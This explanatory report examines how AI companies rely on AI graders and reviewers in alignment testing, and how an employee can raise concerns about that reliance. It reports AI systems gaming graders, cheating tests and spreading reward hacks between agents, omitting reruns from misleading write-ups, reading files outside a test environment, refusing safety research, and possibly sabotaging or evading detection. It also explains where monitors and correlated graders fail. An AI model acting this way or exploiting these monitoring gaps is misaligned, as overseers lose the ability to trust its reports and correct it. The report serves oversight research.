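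The main finding was that in about one training episode in a thousand, Opus 4.8 reasoned about what would please a grader instead of what the task required. So the method can find unusual behavior. But if the first summary leaves out an odd step, the later stages can't detect it, and a researcher has no reason to open the original transcript. To check for such omissions, researchers would have to read some transcripts that the tools had rated as ordinary.

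AI also reviews the reports. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a nearly finished draft of the alignment section for Opus 4.8 and access to many of the company's internal chat channels, which the model could search using helper agents. Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important that staff had discussed.

Mythos Preview found the draft broadly accurate, with no false statements but a few gaps. One was the lack of a test specifically for training-gaming, which means behaving in a particular way to score well in training. Anthropic published the review and agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this.

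Claude had already reviewed the same section for the previous model, Opus 4.7, and the reviewer was apparently Mythos Preview then too. Without instructions to avoid its earlier review, the model found it in the company's files and wrote a very similar one, so Anthropic told it where not to look. Two reviews that agree are worth little if the reviewer copied one from the other, and readers of the system card would not have known about this problem if Anthropic hadn't explained it.

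These reviews have become routine. Anthropic's June system card for Claude Sonnet 5 has a section for one, and in September Mythos 5 reviewed the draft for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic uses these reviews but does not depend on them. It calls them an experimental source of additional assurance, and it would still have an assessment without them. A review only compares a report with what employees said to each other, so it can catch an omission but not a fault that nobody noticed.

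Anthropic acknowledged in September that external evaluators, not its internal tests, had caught recent incidents, including one in which Fable 5.1 read files outside its test environment. The company then looked for gaps in its automated audit and reported thin coverage of very long tasks and of situations with several agents.

The newest Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists the evidence behind Anthropic's assessment: monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability research, which studies a model's inner workings. The list is too general to show where the assessment depends on AI, since either a person or a model could have reviewed the transcripts. Both models also said more often than any other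 recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic said this made their behavior in real use harder to predict.

Three outside organizations, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute, tested the underlying model before release. Their checks were not always fully independent. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR based its conclusions about the model's research ability partly on results that Anthropic had reported to it.

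### How much OpenAI's agents do unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents can finish tasks alone. The figures cover AI research in general, not just safety work. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

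The rates vary widely by type of work:

| Type of task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

The 29% comes from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same study. Of these figures, it covers the work most similar to writing safety tests. OpenAI did not measure safety tests separately, but if the 29% holds for them, people would still have to step in on most of that work. The 79% is for monitoring training runs, which usually means watching for crashes and other technical trouble. It is easy to mistake for a figure about safety monitoring, which requires recognizing misconduct,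 possibly by a model that is hiding it.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers give the agents. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring said people came up with all the main ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents sometimes hand in work that looks complete but needs substantial correction.

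The volume of agent work puts pressure on the people who check it. By October, OpenAI's agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour workdays of work per researcher each day. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day checking this output would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work. Some of the output needs no close reading, but the amount per researcher had grown from 3.1 workdays in mid-August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI said then that people still set the priorities, assess results and decide whether to develop or deploy a system.

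A success rate doesn't measure dependence, though. Agents might complete 79% of a job that people could easily take back, or 25% of a job that people no longer know how to do. A better indication comes from a survey in which OpenAI asked 101 research employees what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The trades were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that many teams would struggle without the agents.

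Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that OpenAI researchers were asking for less help on an internal troubleshooting channel, apparently because agents had taken over much of the debugging, and that one team closed support sessions that people used to staff. The agents were at first an alternative to asking a colleague, but once the sessions closed, that team had one fewer way to get human help. The same could happen to human grading if the people who do it move to other work and nobody trains replacements.

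### Questions that tell use from dependence

Four questions help separate the two. Could the process run for two weeks without AI? Who can check the output? Is the checker from the same model family as what it checks? How much of the output do people read? The table applies these questions to the cases from Anthropic. The answers in the second and third columns are inferences from what the company published.

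| Process | Two weeks without AI? | Who can check it? | Same family? | What people read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging tests for Opus 4.6 | Probably, but more slowly | Engineers who understand the code | Yes, the same model | Unclear; Anthropic warned that teams may accept changes they don't fully understand |
| Behavioral audit of Opus 4.8 | Only with far fewer sessions | Researchers who read the transcripts | Yes, in all three roles | Part of the hundreds or thousands of transcripts read for the whole assessment |
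| Training review of Opus 4.8 | Only for a small sample | Researchers who open the original transcripts | Yes, Opus 4.7 | Summaries and some related transcripts |
| Review of the Opus 4.8 draft | Yes | Staff who took part in the discussions | Yes, Mythos Preview | The draft and the published review |

Every row involves a model from the same family as the one being worked on, so that overlap alone can't show whether a process depends on AI or only uses it. The draft review and the training review both use Claude to check work on Claude, but only the training review would shrink to a fraction of its size if the models were unavailable.

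In the engineer's case, two models from the same family as the model under test grade the transcripts, and people read 5% of them. Suppose that the test produces 10,000 transcripts for each release and that a person needs 15 minutes to read and score one. Five people working full time for two weeks would have 400 hours, enough for 1,600 transcripts, or 16%. The company could not grade everything by hand, but it could grade a sample almost as large as the old 20% if it had five people who still knew how. If a model also plays the user, losing that model might leave the team with no new transcripts to grade. The engineer could check the 15-minute estimate by timing colleagues as they score a few dozen old transcripts.

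The people who read the 5% are the obvious candidates to check the graders, but for the check to be useful, they need to read some transcripts that the graders passed and judge each transcript before seeing its score. If they see the score first, they may go along with it. If they receive only flagged transcripts, they can find false alarms but not misses.

The graders belong to the same model family as the model being tested, but this doesn't prove that they favor it. Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when Anthropic told it that Claude had written them, but it was the first model since Opus 4.7 to do so. The engineer should find out whether anyone has run a similar comparison on the two graders, and whether the graders are told which model wrote the transcripts.

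When people read fewer transcripts, they are more likely to miss a rare fault. If the model misbehaves in 0.1% of the 10,000 transcripts, ten are bad. If people read a random 20%, the chance that their sample includes at least one of the ten is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89), but if they read a random 5%, it is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). A well-chosen 5% could do better than a random 20%, but if the graders choose it, it will work best for the faults they already recognize. In either case, the reader still has to notice the misbehavior.

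The grading in this example depends on AI for coverage, because people could not score all 10,000 transcripts. Whether people can still check the result depends on how the company picks the 5% and whether the readers see the graders' scores first. The engineer doesn't know either yet, but whoever runs the grading can probably answer both questions in a short message.

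## Judging whether the dependence is dangerous, and what reduces it

Suppose the engineer gets reassuring answers to both questions. The company picks the 5% at random, and the readers score each transcript before they see the graders' scores. The process could still be unsafe, because AI grading can go wrong in four ways, and a fix for one may do nothing about another:

- Ordinary error: a grader misreads a long transcript or overlooks a detail. If its mistakes are scattered at random, a second grader will catch most of them.
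- Shared blind spots: related models learn from similar data by similar methods, so both graders may overlook the same fault and agree on the wrong answer.
- Sabotage: a misaligned model deliberately passes bad transcripts, or does poor work on a safety task while seeming to try.
- Loss of human skill and attention: people read so few transcripts, with so few faults in them, that they get worse at spotting one.

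### What a second grader adds

Suppose two graders each miss 10% of faulty transcripts, and a transcript passes only if neither grader flags it. If their misses are independent, both graders miss the same faulty transcript 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so 10 of every 1,000 faulty transcripts pass.

In practice, the two graders may tend to miss the same faults. The correlation between their misses, r, is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both graders always miss the same faults. If each grader misses a fraction p of faults, the fraction missed by both is p² + r × p(1 − p). When p is 10%, this is 0.01 + 0.09r. If r is 0.5, both graders miss the same 5.5% of faults, or 55 per 1,000.

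Human readers find some of the faults that the graders missed. If people read 20% of all transcripts and catch 80% of the faults in them, they find 16% of the missed faults, and about 46 remain. If they read only 5%, they find 4%, and about 53 remain. The table shows how many of every 1,000 faults remain for other values of r.

| Correlation r | After both graders | After people also read 5% | After people also read 20% |
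|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 27 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 53 | 46 |
| 0.8 | 82 | 79 | 69 |
| 1 | 100 | 96 | 84 |

By this count, lowering the percentage from 20% to 5% lets through only about seven more faults per 1,000, while raising the correlation between the graders from 0 to 0.5 lets through 45 more. The engineer noticed the falling percentage, but the correlation may be the bigger problem.

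The count undervalues human reading, though, because a person who finds one missed fault can look for others like it. If a test produces 100 faulty transcripts and both graders miss six of them, people who read 20% of the transcripts have a 65% chance of catching at least one of the six, and people who read 5% have a 22% chance. At 5%, the company would therefore take much longer to learn that its graders miss this kind of fault.

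The calculation also assumes that people are as likely to catch a fault the graders missed as any other fault, though the missed faults are probably harder to see. It counts a small lie and an attempt to disable monitoring as one fault each. The miss rate also depends on the passing rule. If a transcript fails only when both graders flag it, the miss rate at r = 0.5 is 14.5%.

Some faults don't appear in a transcript at all, so no reader, human or AI, can find them there. Anthropic's early analysis of Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of the model trying to game a grader in about 0.5% of sampled training episodes, though the company considered some of these harmless. That is about five times the share of episodes in which the model wrote down reasoning about pleasing a grader. If a model is trying to hide its misbehavior, its faults don't occur at random, so reviewers won't miss them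 at a fixed rate.

### How often AI graders make the same mistakes

The published measurements of r come from tasks other than alignment testing, but they suggest that 0.5 is realistic. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two answers was better, using examples with a trusted label. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. In the engineer's case, an r of 0.56 would mean that both graders missed about 60 faults per 1,000.

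Those three models come from three different companies, so buying a grader from a competitor may not help much. Across all the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation was 0.42 for judges from different companies and 0.40 for three of Google's Gemini models. With these correlations, the formula gives 48 and 46 missed faults per 1,000, which is practically no difference.

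Other researchers did find a benefit from mixing developers. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI labeling for online shops, measured 0.53 between judges from the same family (58 missed faults) and 0.34 between judges from different families (41 missed faults). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more similar errors among models from the same developer, and among accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that errors became more similar as models became more capable. This could explain why the developer made so little difference among the strong models of 2026, although Hossain and colleagues did not establish the cause.

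A weaker model used as the second grader is likely to make more errors. The errors of leading models and small open models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were wrong about a third of the time. If a weak grader missed 34% of faults and a strong one missed 10%, with the same correlation between their misses, the two together would still miss about 44 of every 1,000 faults, and the weak one would probably raise many false alarms.

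At the other extreme, two graders can be nearly identical. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for juries of MiniMax models. If one grader alone misses 100 faults per 1,000, two graders with a correlation of 0.95 together miss 96.

Adding more graders doesn't solve this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. People had labeled each pair 100 times. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. By the same measure, human annotators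 provided as much information as four to six independent ones, which is a reason to keep some people in the process even if each of them is less accurate than a model.

Anthropic used Opus 4.7 in the training review and behavioral audit of Opus 4.8, and also to score how well the new model followed the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Because the two models are closely related, their agreement may reflect what they have in common more than the quality of Opus 4.8.

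Anthropic acknowledged that these scores might reflect the grader's biases, so it tested whether the grader gave higher marks to work labeled as Claude's. That test detects favoritism, but it would not show whether the grader overlooks the same faults as the model it grades. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also examined Opus 4.8, which reduces the concern, but its tests covered fewer situations than Anthropic's own.

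Opus 4.8 could still be safe, and its scores correct, even if the objection is valid. Anthropic could measure the size of the effect by having people and unrelated models score a sample of the same transcripts, then comparing what each missed.

### Evidence about sabotage

Unlike a faulty grader, a saboteur chooses when to fail. The most direct test of this is the UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which examined Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

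Each model worked as a research assistant in a simulated frontier AI company, with tasks such as choosing a monitor for another model or writing data to train one. The assistant could do the work badly on purpose, which would leave the other model less supervised or closer to the assistant's own values. In some scenarios, the research would change the assistant itself. The simulation ran on a modified version of Petri, with Sonnet 4.5 as the investigator.

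The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An AI grader flagged some runs, but people read a subset of them and found only false alarms. Without a confirmed case, the researchers had trouble adjusting the grader, so they relied on people reading transcripts. A company that uses an AI grader to look for something rare has the same problem, because it can't tell how much the grader misses without confirmed examples to test it on.

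The models may also have behaved well because they suspected a test. The early Opus 4.5 mentioned this possibility in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%. Both models often openly refused to help with safety research they found objectionable. Open refusal is easier to deal with than sabotage, but a company that relies on the model still doesn't get its safety research done. Souly and colleagues point out that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident nobody would catch it. Their result also covers only models that were new in late 2025.

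An older argument for low risk is also weaker now. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible. One of the main reasons was that the model made clear errors on complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR later estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Anthropic had also warned that models in the near future might be able to deliberately subvert many of its alignment assessments.

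Visible cheating can be reassuring if it suggests that worse behavior would also be noticed. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any earlier publicly available model. METR's estimate of how long a task it could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating. OpenAI's internal monitoring had caught this behavior, and METR thought that something more serious would probably have been discovered too. METR said it might worry more about a future model that showed much less bad behavior, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

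### Cheating that spreads between agents

Graders can also become alike through contact. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty. They could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, report the test, or break the instructions by writing code that cheated it.

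Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of each other's work, and 94% of those who saw in it that the system had accepted a cheat also cheated. Rejecting cheats helped, but it didn't stop other agents from learning the method. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing the cheats in the record.

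Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating in some conditions. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and 2 after a second.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems, so the percentages don't carry over directly to safety work. The effect's strength outside the laboratory is also uncertain. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that picked up bad behavior from a shared message board, but notes that the agents would probably have found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

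Still, the experiments suggest two easy precautions for the engineer's company. It should keep each grader from seeing the other's scores and start a new session for each batch of transcripts. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and stayed in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that started with an empty record. Fresh agents that took over with only written notes cheated 39% of the time.

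### Work that looks finished

People who check AI work usually start from a score or a written summary, which can mislead even when it says nothing false. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new training method. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

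Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. In its own notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all in its own. The researchers had to check every result and could not tell whether the models were cheating or confused. Even with the records available, it is sometimes hard to tell error from sabotage.

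This was one research problem, and two newer models that already knew the human method did better. But anyone who relied on the write-ups, including an AI grader, would have been misled. Sol and Fable 5 come from different companies, so a reviewer could not have relied on one company's model for an accurate account when the other's was misleading.

Proper checking takes a lot of time. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents spent six days on each of two research questions, and the people who had studied those questions rejected both of the agents' papers. The team then spent more than a hundred hours analyzing the agents' logs to understand what had gone wrong.

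Few companies will spend that long on each result, and people who check less may get worse at it. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports that most of the people Clark meets at frontier labs and around Silicon Valley code entirely through AI, and increasingly have it write the tests and check the code too. This shows that people are handing over checking, but not that they have lost the ability to do it. Direct evidence of such a loss among safety staff seems to be missing.

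Reviewers in the engineer's case could lose attention because they would see so few bad transcripts. With ten per release, as before, people who read a random 5% of transcripts would see an average of one bad one every two releases, and people who read 20% would see two per release. Someone who has read hundreds of harmless transcripts in a row may start to skim, and a new employee could work for months without seeing a real fault.

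### The argument for automating alignment research

Using fewer AI models in safety work would reduce some of these risks, but it has drawbacks. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* puts the number of full-time researchers working on catastrophic AI risk at about 100 when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about six times that by 2025. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's study of Anthropic estimated AI capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If that pace continues, people doing safety work without AI will fall further behind.

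Companies can move more people to safety work, and OpenAI recorded a 77% rise in human work on safety and alignment from January to September 2026. But the amount of AI work is growing much faster. Daily AI use by OpenAI's median researcher, valued at list prices, rose by 62% in a single month.

Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic researcher, argues that automating alignment research will be crucial to preventing increasingly capable AI from causing havoc. Jan Leike, who moved to Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, thinks researchers can solve an easier problem than aligning superintelligence themselves. They need to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust even more than themselves to do it well. That model could then work on aligning superintelligence. Leike acknowledged in January that researchers were still working "on easy mode", because models weren't really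 superhuman yet.

The main reply is that it would be hard to know whether such a model deserved this trust. Some results are easy to check, such as whether a program runs or crashes, but results in much of alignment research are less clear-cut. If an AI researcher proposes a new way to measure honesty, and models then score well on it, the measure may be good or the models may have learned to satisfy a bad one. The more original the proposal, the fewer people can judge it.

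AI reviewers have had mixed results on fuzzy work. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that, in the two rejected research projects, the agents' own reviewer mostly returned a "weak reject", while human experts rejected the papers outright. The agents consulted several review tools and gave most weight to the most lenient. Inc. Russia reports a similar test at Carnegie Mellon University, in which GPT-6 Astra judged 135 research papers written by AI systems. Scientists agreed with all its verdicts on the direction of the research, but with only about two-thirds of its verdicts on scientific quality. Astra was still useful, since it failed 114 of the papers on scientific integrity, often because the AI systems had described work they hadn't done.

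Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks overconfidence will become more dangerous as models improve, because people will be less able to tell when a model is confident but wrong. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, says training can penalize a model for drawing attention to flaws in its own work, which teaches it not to report them. Mistakes could also accumulate. If a model with a blind spot designs its successor's training, the successor may inherit the blind spot and then help design the next model.

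Leike and his critics agree that an automated researcher has to earn trust. They disagree about whether people can establish that trust in time, and nobody has yet shown a reliable way to do it. Grading transcripts is an easier case than original research, because people can usually read a disputed transcript and settle what happened. The engineer's company can therefore use AI graders without resolving the whole debate, as long as it keeps enough skilled readers to settle disputes. It has less reason to trust the graders on kinds of misbehavior that people have never labeled.

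### Comparing the fixes

The table compares five ways to reduce the danger. The hours are based on the earlier assumptions of 10,000 transcripts per release and 15 minutes to read each one.

| Fix | Main cost | What it catches best | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grader from another developer | Fees, and sharing confidential transcripts | Ordinary errors, and favoritism toward the company's own models | Faults that all leading models tend to miss |
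| A fixed human sampling rate | 125 hours at 5%, 500 hours at 20% | Unfamiliar faults, and a gradual decline in human reading | Rare faults outside the sample |
| Planted faults | Time to write or find realistic examples | Blind spots for known kinds of fault, and inattentive readers | Faults that nobody thought to plant |
| Human sign-off | A few hours, if the person examines the evidence | Missing tests and unexplained changes | Problems absent from what the person reads |
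| Outside review | Weeks of work and access to secrets | Assumptions that everyone inside shares | Anything the company withholds |

A company can quickly add a grader from another developer, but the measured correlations between models' errors make its benefit uncertain. It may help more against sabotage, because a model from a different company seems less likely to share a hidden goal with the model under test. The studies of ordinary errors can't confirm this inference. The company would also have to send sensitive transcripts to a competitor or run an open model itself.

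A fixed minimum sampling rate would have prevented the quiet change that worried the engineer. The company would write down the minimum, such as 20%, and require a named person to approve any reduction and record the reason. The better reasons to spend the extra 375 hours per release are to find out whether the graders have a problem and to keep people in practice, because people would catch too few faults directly to easily justify the time.

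Planted faults measure the problem more efficiently. The company mixes transcripts with known misbehavior, unlabeled, into the ordinary ones, then counts how many each grader misses and how many both miss. If human readers get planted transcripts too, they see faults more often and the company learns how many they catch. The examples have to be realistic, because models can often recognize an artificial situation. They also cover only the faults that someone has thought of, so they can't replace random human reading.

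Human sign-off is the fix that takes the least effort and the easiest to turn into a formality. Someone who approved Epoch AI's experiment from the models' write-ups would have missed the repeated runs. Sign-off is useful only if the person signing reads some original transcripts, knows how many people and models graded the rest, and can hold up the release. An objection without that power may achieve little. In a group of AI research agents that tbreak describes, one agent's exploit helped to clear the last 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents audited the fake proofs, warned others or filed complaints, but they had no way to stop the exploit.

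Outside reviewers can question assumptions that employees no longer notice. Anthropic asked METR and an internal team, Alignment Stress-Testing, to review the argument in its 2025 pilot report on sabotage. It let both groups see the passages it removed from the public version and asked them whether the removals were appropriate. It then edited the report in response to their comments. The report took more than two months to go from draft to final version. Such a review is too slow to repeat for every model if releases are weeks apart, but a reviewer could examine the grading method once or twice a year.

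The value of a review also depends on what the reviewer can see and publish. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. The public version of METR's study of Anthropic's research speed left out some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, so readers can't fully check those conclusions.

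For the engineer, a trial with planted faults is probably the best first step, because it would answer the main question without changing the whole process. The company could plant 200 faulty transcripts. If each grader misses about 20 and both miss about 2, their errors are close to independent, and the second grader catches most of what the first misses. If both miss about 11, the correlation is about 0.5. If both miss nearly all of the same 20, the second grader adds almost nothing, and the 5% that people read is the only real check on the first.

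## Raising the concern inside the company

The engineer probably can't run a trial with planted faults without other people's approval. Someone has to allow altered transcripts into a live test, and someone has to accept that the release may slip if the graders do badly. The engineer's chances of getting that approval depend on how precise the request is and who receives it.

### Preparing the request

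The procedure has six steps:

1. Record the facts: what changed, when, and how the engineer found out. "People read 5% of the transcripts, down from 20%" is a fact. "The team is cutting corners" is a guess about motives that somebody will dispute.
2. State which commitment or risk is at stake. The engineer should look for a sentence in the safety framework, risk report, system card or test plan that no longer matches the practice. If there is none, the report has to explain what could go wrong.
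3. Ask for a specific change by a specific date. A plea to take testing more seriously leaves the manager with nothing to approve.
4. Choose the route. The manager is usually the fastest, unless the manager made the change or has already refused to reconsider it.
5. Keep a lawful record of what the engineer sent, who received it and what they answered.
6. Decide in advance when to go higher, so that the decision doesn't depend on how a tense meeting went.

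The engineer might write this to a manager on February 8, five weeks before a release decision:

> Subject: Human review of alignment-test transcripts
>
> In the tests for our last release, people read 5% of the 10,000 transcripts, down from 20% for the release before. Two models from the same family as the model under test grade every transcript. I took these figures from the test records on February 4. The readers get a random sample and score it before they see the graders' scores, so that part of the check seems sound. I don't know how often both graders miss the same fault, and I can't find anyone who has measured it. I have no evidence that a bad transcript has passed. We wrote in our last risk report that people read one in five transcripts, which is no longer true. Before the release decision on March 15, I would like to add 200 transcripts with known faults to the test. If more than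 five get past both graders, people should read 20% for this release. Whatever the result, we should either return to 20% or report the change. The extra reading would take about 375 hours, so I need an answer by February 19. If you can't decide this, who can?

The engineer found the deadline by counting backward. Five people need almost two weeks for 375 hours of reading, so they have to start on March 1. The trial takes the week before that, which makes Friday, February 19, the last useful day for a decision.

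Suppose each grader misses a tenth of the faults. If their misses are independent, there is only about a 2% chance that more than five of the 200 transcripts would get past both graders. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, there is about a 3% chance that five or fewer would. A cutoff of five would therefore usually distinguish the two cases, and because the engineer names it beforehand, nobody can argue afterward that seven was a good result.

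Record-keeping needs more care than the other steps. OpenAI (2026), for example, counts taking documents outside its computer systems as theft unless the law protects it, and forbids unapproved communication channels. An engineer who forwards transcripts to a private email address could be investigated. It is safer to leave the originals where they are, note their titles and locations in the company's own system, and ask for answers in writing. A lawyer can advise on what the engineer may keep at home.

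In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. It denied that their safety concerns had played any part, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

A good record also matters because a court may not enforce a company's promise not to retaliate. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) points out that internal policies usually don't create enforceable rights, especially where the employment contract lets the company dismiss people at will. It cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. That figure doesn't show how risky an internal report is, because it leaves out reports that didn't lead to retaliation.

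As the last step, the engineer could decide on February 8 that if no answer has come by February 22, they will go to a named officer or the compliance team that day. A refusal alone need not trigger this. The concern may be resolved if the manager explains that another team now reads its own 20% sample, but if the manager only replies that the graders are very good, the question about shared mistakes is still unanswered.

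Anonymity is an option at this stage, but it may offer little protection if only four people know the figures and one of them has just asked the manager about them.

### A breach or a disagreement

If the company wrote in its risk report that people read one in five transcripts, and they now read one in 20, the engineer in the sample is reporting a possible breach. An investigator can check this by comparing the report with the test records, without settling whether AI graders are reliable.

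Without that sentence, the engineer is arguing that a permitted practice is unsafe. Competent people may disagree about this, so the objection is ordinary dissent, even if the danger is the same.

AI dependence will often fall into this second category. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for instance, sets no minimum share of transcripts for people to read, so a team can hand more and more of the grading to AI without violating the policy.

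Presenting a disagreement as a breach can get it investigated, but if the investigator finds that the rules allow 5%, the company can close the report as unsubstantiated without anyone having looked at the graders. An engineer with both kinds of concern can send them separately, so that if the company rejects one, the other stays open.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's published reporting channel covers possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and staff can use it anonymously or by name. Under the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic has to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms and document its findings. It updates the board every quarter on all such reports, including those it could not substantiate. If it confirms a report that involves a material safety risk, it has to tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

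Three months is a long time when releases come weeks apart. A report that Anthropic hasn't yet confirmed could reach the board after the model is released, so an engineer with a deadline should put the release date in the report's first line.

The Responsible Scaling Officer helps approve risk reports, interprets the policy, and handles complaints that someone has breached it. These roles can conflict, because a complaint that a risk report misdescribes the testing could go to a person who approved the description. The engineer can instead choose the other executive recipient.

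If the complaint is about the officer's own conduct, at least one board member must receive it. Under an earlier version of the reporting rules, which AIWI summarized, such complaints went to Anthropic's president. The current rules don't require the board member to come from outside management, and they have no separate procedure for complaints about the chief executive.

Whether the engineer's case would count as a breach at Anthropic depends on what the company had published and what it did next. When Anthropic describes a protection in a risk report, it must either follow that description or track and report noteworthy changes, generally in a later risk report. It could therefore cut human reading from 20% to 5% if it reported the change. The engineer might have to wait up to six months for the next report to find out whether it disclosed the cut.

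The engineer could still use the channel before then. Anthropic also wrote that it should make a strong attempt to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk. The engineer can ask who assessed the effect of the lower percentage and, if nobody did, report that specific gap. The company may answer that the change was too small to be noteworthy, but the Responsible Scaling Officer would have to interpret whether it was.

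Other passages can't establish a breach, even if they look useful. Anthropic's advice on evidence an AI may have tampered with is a recommendation for the whole industry, which the company doesn't commit to following if others don't. The goals in its safety roadmap are public targets rather than hard commitments.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* explains that the company has a separate compliance framework for SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. A practice could depart from that framework without breaching the Responsible Scaling Policy, so an employee's report should name the document and quote the sentence that the practice appears to violate. For wrongdoing outside the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, that it had a whistleblowing policy but kept it private.

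The policy doesn't list the Long-Term Benefit Trust among the recipients of staff reports. The trust's members include the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and, since October 2026, the physicist Christopher Stubbs, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the board's directors, but it can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which draws on Anthropic's filing for a share offering.

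Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to ask for an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's list of policy changes. This power bears more directly on AI dependence, because a trustee who doubted the grading method could get an independent opinion without replacing anyone on the board.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's policy covers more people and more subjects. Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company can report both misconduct and AI safety concerns. The company handles the two kinds of report differently.

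Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, including intentional violations of the rules on safe development and testing. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator, who collects documents, interviews people and takes the findings to the appropriate manager. The person who reported gets an update within 30 days, barring unusual circumstances. For some kinds of complaint, including retaliation, OpenAI may also ask the person 30 to 45 days after closing the case whether they have suffered for reporting.

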